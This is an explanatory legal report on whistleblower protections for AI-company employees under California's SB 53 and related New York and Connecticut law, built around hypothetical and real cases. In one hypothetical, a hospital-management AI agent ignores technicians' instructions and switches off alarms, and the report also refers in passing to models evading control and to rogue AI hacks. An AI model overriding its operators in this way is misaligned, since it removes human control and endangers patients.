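SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, but LawAI notes that it does not protect warnings about that risk as such. Suppose a security engineer thinks thieves could copy a model's weights because too many people have access. Preventing this is her job, so she is probably a covered employee. But SB 53 protects her warning only if the theft could lead to a catastrophe, or if the company is breaking one of its duties by leaving the weights so exposed.

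### How the companies' duties widen what employees can report

Each duty in Chapter 25.1 creates a new kind of violation that employees can report. The table shows the main duties.

| Duty | Who has it | A breach that an employee could report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The framework promises a second review before release, and managers skip it |
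| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | The summary leaves out a worrying result |
| Send OES summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company assesses a model used only by its own staff and sends nothing |
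| Report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Managers wait until a repair is ready |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; large ones also about compliance with their frameworks | A blog post describes tests that never took place |

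The duty to comply with the framework makes a company's own promises legally binding. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, had pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a large developer that did so would break the law, and any of its employees could report it. But the company writes the framework, and SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must address without setting a safety standard. If a company promises little, its employees will have few breaches to report. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

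The ban on false statements does not depend on the framework and is not limited to published documents. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who had reasonable cause to suspect a violation is protected even if the exemption applies, as it might if a manager honestly relied on an outdated test report.

SB 53 is weakest when a company stays silent about a danger it discovers after release. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that developers do not have to update their assessment when they find a new risk, or report its specifics before harm has occurred. Only covered employees are protected if they report such a risk. But if the company knows about the danger and still repeats its old assurance that the model is safe, it violates the ban on false statements, and every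 employee may report that.

### Three examples

In a hypothetical case, an AI company employee named Ana finds that an unreleased model can guide someone with basic training in biology through making a deadly pathogen, including steps that no public source explains. Her manager removes the result from the summary, and the company plans to release the model in six weeks. SB 53 protects Ana if she tells the attorney general that day, even if the company has not yet broken any law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a foreseeable and material risk of a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and that this poses a specific and substantial danger, but she does not need to prove that people will die.

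Luis, who designs the company's website, sees the result in a shared folder. He is not a covered employee, so he has no protection for reporting the danger itself. Before the release, he can rely on section 1102.5 only if he reasonably believes that the company has already broken a rule, for example by ignoring its framework. On release day, the transparency report omits the result. That omission is a breach, and section 1102.5 protects him if he reports it, but by then the public can use the model.

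Mei works for an outside firm that ran some of the tests under an NDA. She is not an employee of the developer, and SB 53 does not override the NDA. Once the developer has published the incomplete report, section 1102.5 seems to stop her firm from punishing her for reporting the breach to the state, but it does not stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

The company announces that independent experts checked all of its biological weapons tests, but they saw only two of the nine. The statement concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, and it is probably materially misleading. Section 1102.5 protects Luis, Ana and the receptionist if they report it to a manager or to any government agency, including OES. Section 1107.1 also protects Ana. None of them is protected if they go to a newspaper. If the company had instead exaggerated how well the model translates Spanish, SB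 53 would not apply, and an employee would have to rely on section 1102.5 and the law on false advertising.

**A danger likely to kill 30 people.** Ana's company supplies an agent that runs a hospital group's systems. Her team finds that the agent sometimes ignores technicians' instructions and switches off alarms. They estimate that one such failure would probably kill 30 patients. Ignoring the technicians may count as evading a user's control, but 30 deaths are too few to meet SB 53's threshold, so the law does not protect Ana for reporting this danger, although she is a covered employee. Section 1102.5 does not help unless the company has broken a law. New York's broader standard could protect the same warning.

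Other facts could change this answer. If the failure would also seriously injure 25 patients, the total would be 55, which is above the threshold of 50. If the team thinks there is a one in ten chance of more than 50 deaths, Ana could argue that this is a foreseeable and material risk, even though 30 deaths is the most likely outcome. She could also report a breach if the company made a false statement or broke a promise in its framework. And if the agent runs on a frontier model and a loss of control kills even one patient, the company must report it within 15 days. Any employee could report the company for failing to do so, though nobody was protected when warning that 30 patients might die.

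### How contractors dropped out of the bill

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also contained whistleblower protections. Wiener introduced a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which combined whistleblower protections with a plan for a public computing cluster. It protected every employee of a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The bill's sponsors argued, as the open letter of 2024 had, that ordinary protections miss dangers that no law forbids. The committee had received no opposition by the time of its hearing and passed the bill 13 to 0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

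The bill grew over the summer to include most of the duties in chapter 25.1. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes protections for employees and contractors and a ban on contracts that stop outside evaluators from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. This ban would have freed Mei's firm to speak, but it did not forbid the developer from dropping the firm afterwards.

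| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Every employee | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Outside evaluators | No protection | No contract may stop them reporting | No protection |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm must arise | No single-incident rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
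| Cyberattacks | Any | Conducting one or helping with one | Only with no meaningful human oversight |

Most of the narrowing happened between 2 and 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an 11 September analysis of the new text, noted that the bill no longer protected auditors or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) who worked for third parties. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1 that day. One change widened the protections by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50.

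The public record does not show who asked for contractors to be removed from the bill. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

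### Whether the narrow coverage is justified

Gandhi defends the final text by arguing that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly against companies. He wanted to balance protecting the public with protecting trade secrets. LawAI, which criticises much of the Act, accepts a related advantage, because the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. This matters if the recipients lack expertise. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, where no respondent from the frontier companies was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people answered.

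SB 53 does not protect anyone who tells the public, which weakens the argument about leaks. A covered employee's report is exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing it to other officials. Wider coverage would therefore have sent more reports to the attorney general and to managers, but none to newspapers. Companies can still reasonably worry that keeping more copies of a secret in government offices makes theft more likely. The trade groups opposing the bill raised this concern about the risk summaries that developers must send to OES.

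The case for expert reporters also does not explain why the Act leaves out outside evaluators, who are often experts themselves. Ganz and Koch consider them best placed to oversee models because they lack a company's conflicting incentives. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, complained that the bill had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Narrow coverage can also harm the people who are covered. LawAI warns that the fewer people who may use a company's anonymous channel, the more easily the company can work out who wrote a report.

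### Whether the threshold is too high

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented, since other states' laws on reporting dangers can cover serious harm to a single person. It expects the threshold to discourage reports because employees cannot easily predict the size of an accident that has never happened. Rosenberg told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove the damage in advance.

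This overstates what the Act requires, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. The newspaper also wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before it causes any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, defended the protections at the September hearing as a way for well-meaning insiders to warn of such dangers. In practice, though, a researcher who thinks an accident might kill between 20 and 80 people cannot know how a judge would later treat her estimate, and her job may depend on the ruling.

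Business groups objected that even this standard was too vague. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that employees and companies need a clear rule. They preferred to rely on existing law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of unsafe working conditions. They also cited Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting warnings about dangers to public health, but that Act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. Protection for reports about working conditions would help a technician at risk from a faulty machine in her own workplace, but it would do little for Ana, whose warning concerns patients at a hospital where she doesn't work.

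## SB 53: internal channels, retaliation remedies and the first year

An employee who knows that SB 53 covers her report still has to decide whether to rely on it. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code restricts what her employer can make her sign, gives some employees a way to report anonymously, and sets the rules for a lawsuit if the company retaliates against her.

### The ban on silencing contracts

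A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee (one responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents) from making the reports that section 1107.1 protects. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Suppose Ana tests whether a developer's models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer has her sign an NDA that requires a manager's consent before she writes to the attorney general. The developer breaks the law by entering into that contract, even if Ana never wants to write.

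The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is broader than SB 53 because it forbids anything that impedes a report, including clauses like Foot Locker's that only made employees give up a whistleblower award. SB 53 forbids only contracts that "prevent" a report, and a court might decide that a clause making a report expensive does not prevent it.

SB 53 also refers to covered employees without mentioning former ones. OpenAI gave its old release to departing employees, and the equity contract allowed them 60 days to sign, so some could have signed after their last day. A company that used such a release now could argue that the signer was no longer an employee. It might well lose, because the California Legislature instructed courts to construe the Act liberally.

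SB 53 sets no fine for a silencing contract. The SEC can penalise a company after reading its paperwork, but under SB 53 the employee would have to sue, perhaps before she has anything to report. Few people would sue, since doing so would reveal to their employer that they are thinking about reporting.

### Telling employees their rights

Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace at all times and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can write to each covered employee once a year and make sure they acknowledge the letter. Luskin (2025) criticises the Act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with recognising that workers need to learn their rights.

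The developer's choice between posting a notice and sending letters may matter if there is a later dispute over who is covered. To send letters, a company has to decide who should get one. A security engineer whose status is unclear would have good evidence that he is covered if the company had written to him every January. A poster does not commit the company to any view of who is covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that notice must go to all employees. That is more than the Act requires, but a company that followed the advice would spare its staff some guesswork.

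### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's duties under chapter 25.1. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done. It therefore needs a way to write to someone it cannot identify, such as a numbered mailbox run by an outside hotline.

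The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this the channel's most valuable feature because it lets the board see what worries employees and whether managers respond. The 2024 open letter had asked for a reporting route to regulators and an independent organisation as well.

The process may be too slow for an urgent danger. Suppose that, six weeks before the release, Ana uses it to report the pathogen result from the earlier example. If the last quarterly report went out a week before she wrote, the next might not be due until six weeks after the release. She would have had one monthly update by the release date. SB 53 does not require her to report internally first, so she could go to the attorney general on the first day.

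When a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the Act exempts the company from having to share it with that person, but does not forbid anyone to do so. The exemption does not cover accused managers below officer rank. If the manager who removed Ana's result from the summary is not an officer, the Act does not prevent him from seeing her report.

### Where anonymity fails

LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify who wrote a report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. The risk is greatest when few people could have written it. Suppose the company has 60 covered employees, six of whom run biological tests, and the server's records show that four people opened the file containing the pathogen result. Ana's manager can narrow the candidates from 60 to four without reading her report closely, and her phrasing may then identify her.

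LawAI suggests that letting all employees use the channel would increase the number of people who could have written a given report. That would help someone reporting a misleading blog post, which anyone in the company might have noticed. It would not help Ana, because only four people saw the file. She could leave out details that point to her, but an investigator would probably need them.

SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process for internal reports. LawAI warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. OpenAI's in-house legal team is among those that handle its reports.

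An employee may use the channel properly and still have no protection from retaliation. She can report anonymously if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose Ana's colleague reports a rumour that managers are hiding test results, and the company works out who he is and dismisses him. A court could accept that he was sincere and still find that a rumour was not reasonable cause.

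Covered employees can also call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7, which created the hotline, requires the state to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, but doesn't guarantee this afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the state's channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore a little too harsh.

### Proving retaliation

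Section 1107.1 uses the same two-step test as Sarbanes-Oxley. If a company punishes an employee who made a report, the employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

The difference in standards can decide a case. Suppose the jurors agree that Ana's report played some part in her dismissal, but think it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. The company would win on that point under the ordinary standard. But California juries are told that "clear and convincing" means highly probable, so under that standard 60% is not enough and Ana wins.

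SB 53 repeats the test that section 1102.6 applies to ordinary whistleblower claims, so courts will probably follow their earlier decisions on that section. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), PPG dismissed a sales representative who had reported that his manager told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. PPG said he had performed badly. The California Supreme Court held that he only had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, not that PPG's explanation was false. PPG then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

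The employer can still win outright. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a jury found that a social worker's reports of suspected abuse had contributed to how her employer treated her, but that the employer would have treated her the same way without them. A state appeals court held that the second finding defeated her claim completely.

CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide from an organisation that trains California lawyers, advises developers to log complaints and investigations, and calls these records critical if a retaliation claim arises. Good records help an honest employer prove its reasons for acting against an employee. They also show when managers learned of a complaint, which is often what the employee most needs to prove.

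### The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

An OpenAI safety executive lost her job in the month SB 53 took effect. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called false. She had objected to a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, and The Wall Street Journal reported that she doubted the company could keep this material away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

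SB 53 would not cover her concerns about child safety, however many children the feature harmed. A catastrophic risk requires a single incident, whereas a chatbot would harm teenagers in many separate conversations. The harm would also involve none of the kinds of model behaviour that the Act lists.

Section 1102.5 could protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law. SB 243, a California law that also took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to keep the bots from producing sexually explicit images for users the operators know are minors. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot, or that a feature it had not launched could not have broken any law.

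If a court found her objection protected, the burden of proof would help her. California law presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected reports, including reports of lawbreaking, though the employer can rebut this. SB 53 itself contains no such presumption, but a gap of a few weeks would still be evidence that the objection contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even if she had not objected.

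A court would want to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who judged the complaint knew about her objection, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. OpenAI would have a strong case if the complaint came before her objection and an independent investigator upheld it, but a weak one if it normally gave a warning for such conduct. None of this evidence is public, so outsiders cannot tell from the burden of proof alone which side would win.

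### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable AI, in April 2024. He had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, with sensitive details removed. He also said the company had told him that it fired him instead of warning him because of the memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

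SB 53 did not exist then. Under the Act, a memo to the board about stolen model weights could count as a protected disclosure if he was a covered employee and theft could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe. The Act would not protect sending the planning document to outside researchers, so OpenAI would have an independent reason to discipline him. But if he could prove that OpenAI would only have warned him had he not sent the memo, OpenAI could not show that it would have dismissed him anyway.

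### What a court can order

The strongest remedy in section 1107.1 is an early injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. When it decides whether relief is just and proper, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to the person who sued. An appeal does not suspend the order. Early relief matters because a case can take a long time, and Trevor Murray's case against UBS had no final judgment after thirteen years.

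Suppose the company dismisses Ana and a judge orders it to take her back within a month. She would keep most of the $500,000 in pay that she feared losing in the earlier illustration, and her shares would continue to vest if the order restores her full terms. Seeing her return may encourage her colleagues as much as her dismissal frightened them. But the order could not make her managers trust her, and the company could still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

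If an employee wins her retaliation case, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. She can also seek damages for any harm she suffered, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But SB 53 does not bar companies from requiring private arbitration, so an employee who agreed to arbitration when she was hired may have to argue over whether a court can hear her claim.

Section 1102.5 protects a whistleblower's relatives at the same employer when the whistleblower reports lawbreaking, but SB 53 has no equivalent for reports of danger. LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An employee might be willing to risk her own job to report a danger, but not her husband's.

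### The size of the penalties

| What the developer does | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer hides a critical safety incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A smaller frontier developer hides a critical safety incident | SB 53 names nobody | None in SB 53 |
| Retaliates against a whistleblower | Employee or state Labor Commissioner | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus what the employee wins |
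| Imposes a silencing contract or runs no anonymous channel | Probably the employee, by suing | None in SB 53 |

LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in about ten minutes. The $1 million cap is also low for such a company, but it is a hundred times higher, so a large developer could face a much bigger penalty for a misleading blog post than for dismissing the employee who reported it. LawAI accepts that damages and injunctions could deter retaliation better than the fine. Ana's pay and equity would be worth far more than $10,000, but the company would have to pay them only if she sued and won.

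A large developer can make its promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers more expensive to break by including it in its published framework. Large developers that do not comply with their frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million, so breaking the promise is arguably a violation that the attorney general can penalise.

### What the companies promise their own staff

SB 53 requires large developers to have a reporting process and to inform covered employees of their rights. It does not require them to publish their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to release.

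OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers reports made in good faith but without reasonable cause, though this protection is only a company promise. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

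xAI's 2025 risk management framework has a brief statement that employees can raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A danger that is serious but not imminent seems to fall outside it. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report misconduct. These codes cover the whole business, from bribery to harassment. An employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model would have to find a company rule that it breaks.

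### Who is covered now

OpenAI is probably no longer the only large frontier developer, as it was in LawAI's January 2026 count. xAI almost certainly qualifies because it is now part of SpaceX and the Act counts affiliates' revenue. Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million a year, so their coverage depends on whether they have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In December 2025, Anthropic released a framework for complying with SB 53, which suggests it considers itself covered.

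California may make this easier to determine. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the definitions apply. Being able to verify this would help an employee deciding whether to report as much as it would help a regulator.

### Reports, lawsuits and enforcement in the first year

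By early December 2026, no retaliation lawsuit under section 1107.1 and no civil penalty under SB 53 had become public. The best-known accusation of a breach came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could argue only about the framework's wording, but employees would know how the company had understood the rule before the release. Any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach could report it under section 1102.5.

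The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Act did not cover the Hugging Face attack, a gap that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

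The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact the office. Section 1102.5 protects OpenAI's employees if they respond, because it covers information given to a public body conducting an investigation. It does not protect the company's outside evaluators, who may know as much as the employees.

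Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on unfair competition law. The groups want court orders, not damages, and they are not suing on behalf of any employee.

### Whether the state can check what companies tell it

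On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long review of how California is implementing SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The Carnegie review treats the Act as a first step whose results depend on decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One member of the writing group has since moved to Anthropic and another to OES, the state agency that receives incident reports, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

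The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the Act supports this criticism, because it requires companies to send OES summaries of some risk assessments but does not authorise OES to inspect the tests behind them. LawAI adds that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company creates a danger without breaking the law.

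California has also begun to regulate people who audit AI companies, through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws do not require audits, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Auditors will have to register from 2029, though a later executive order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies. These verifiers could find some dangers without waiting for an employee to report them, but as outsiders they would not be covered employees under SB 53.

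More legislation may follow. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposals Engadget describes concern monitoring and cybersecurity and would not change who can blow the whistle. On 18 November, the state published recommendations, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

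### The first official count

Starting 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of covered employees' reports. The summary will contain only anonymised, combined information and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so if very few people reported, it may reveal little beyond a number. It will cover only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so Ana's anonymous report to her company would not appear. A report from Luis, the website designer, about a misleading safety statement would also be left out, because he is not a covered employee. A count of zero could mean that companies are safe, that employees are afraid to report, or that covered employees reported only to their managers.

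## New York, Connecticut and Illinois

California's SB 53 protects a warning about a danger that breaks no law only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. New York's law sets no such minimum and applies to any business with at least one employee. Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026 that borrow much of California's text but differ on who can enforce them.

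### New York's general whistleblower law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an employer's practice to a supervisor or a public body. The employee must reasonably believe either that the practice breaks a law or that it "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The second ground doesn't require a violation of law or a particular number of deaths, so it could cover Ana's warning that a hospital agent would probably kill 30 patients.

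New York has treated lawbreaking and danger to the public as separate grounds for protection only since 26 January 2022. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* gives that effective date. Before then, courts routinely dismissed claims if the reported violation created no specific danger to public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. In an older ruling published on Leagle, an employee who had reported a failure to check job applicants' legal status lost because that failure was not a substantial and specific danger. The same report could now qualify as one about lawbreaking.

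Section 740 does not define a "substantial and specific danger." Ana could point to three failures in 200 runs, but a colleague who feared that AI agents in general were becoming harder to control would have a weaker claim.

Unlike SB 53, the section covers former employees and individual freelancers, so it would protect a freelance tester who invoices an AI company. It probably would not protect Mei, who works for an outside testing firm, because the danger must come from her own employer's practices.

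An employee who wants to go to a public body must first make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. SB 53 has no such rule. Telling a supervisor makes the employee a likely suspect if inspectors arrive later. The employee may go to the public body first if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the practice, or already knows of it and will not correct it. The other exceptions concern physical harm and the welfare of minors. If Ana's manager has already deleted a test result, she has a good case for going straight to the state, but a court might disagree.

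An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court can order the employer to reinstate her and to pay her lost wages, her legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful, malicious or wanton violations, punitive damages. If her claim had no basis in law or fact, the court can order her to pay the employer's legal fees.

Section 740 sets a lower standard of proof for employers than SB 53 does. An employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and it does not need clear and convincing evidence. The jurors in the earlier example, who thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed Ana anyway, would therefore find for the company in New York.

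Section 740 also does not ban contracts that silence employees. In May 2026 the legislature passed a bill that would void contract terms waiving or limiting employees' rights under the Labor Law, but the governor had not signed it when National Law Review (2026) described it.

### The RAISE Act

New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days.

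An early draft of New York's RAISE Act would have protected employees who reported serious risks from AI models, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025). The final Act appears to have no such protections. Governor Hochul's announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, covers safety protocols, incident reports, a new oversight office and penalties, but not whistleblowers.

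No public explanation for the change has emerged. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had pressed for the Act to mirror SB 53 more closely, but did not connect this to whistleblowers. Mirroring SB 53 would not explain the change, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers. One plausible reason is that section 740 already protected many of the same reports.

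The RAISE Act still gives employees more to report, because section 740 protects reports of any breach of law. From January, if managers confirm a critical safety incident and do not report it for a week, an engineer in New York could report that as a breach. In California, the company would usually have eight more days to report the incident, unless it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

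Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors, calls it the strongest AI transparency law in the country. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, includes it in its "AI Terrible Ten".

### The New York Attorney General's call for reports

Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* that on 17 September 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies. Workers can send confidential complaints through her office's secure online portal. In a statement quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, James said that AI's potential does not entitle anyone to break the law or endanger New Yorkers.

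A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the powers behind James's call. She can already enforce the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security, and seek civil remedies under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. She also has broad authority to sue over violations of law, and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January. In November she announced a unit to lead that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still seeking lawyers late that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

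These powers mostly concern lawbreaking, although the call also invited reports of unsafe conduct. If Ana warns James about a danger that breaks no law, section 740 can protect her, but James may have no legal power to act. In the NHS model, insiders are less willing to report when they doubt that the recipient can act.

The portal does not remove the duty to tell a supervisor first. An engineer who answered James's call without speaking to her manager could lose her protection unless an exception applied. The duty does not apply to employees who give information to a public body that is already investigating the practice, but an employee may not know whether there is an investigation.

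### Connecticut: protection without disclosure

Connecticut's rules are in section 2 of Public Act 26-15, the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed the act on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), and section 2 took effect on 1 October. The section applies to anyone doing business in the state who trains, or intends to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

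Section 2 protects covered employees, defined much as in SB 53, who reasonably believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same threshold as California's but does not include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Evasion counts only if the model also gives expert help with a weapon, or commits a cyberattack or a listed crime without human oversight.

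Section 2's wording may leave a large gap. It forbids a developer to make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that allows managers to punish these employees. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* treats this as a ban on retaliation, which was probably the aim. But a company that dismissed Ana without citing any rule or contract could argue that it had not violated the section. The section also does not list who may receive a warning about danger. SB 53 names managers as possible recipients, but Connecticut's clause mentions them only as people who might retaliate.

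Connecticut's maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, a tenth of California's penalty for retaliation. But Connecticut's attorney general can sue over an unlawful contract or a missing reporting channel and ask for a court order that stays in force during an appeal. California's SB 53 gives no official that power. A Connecticut employee who finds an unlawful clause could therefore report it to the attorney general without suing. Section 2 does not give her a right to sue, though it leaves other legal remedies in place.

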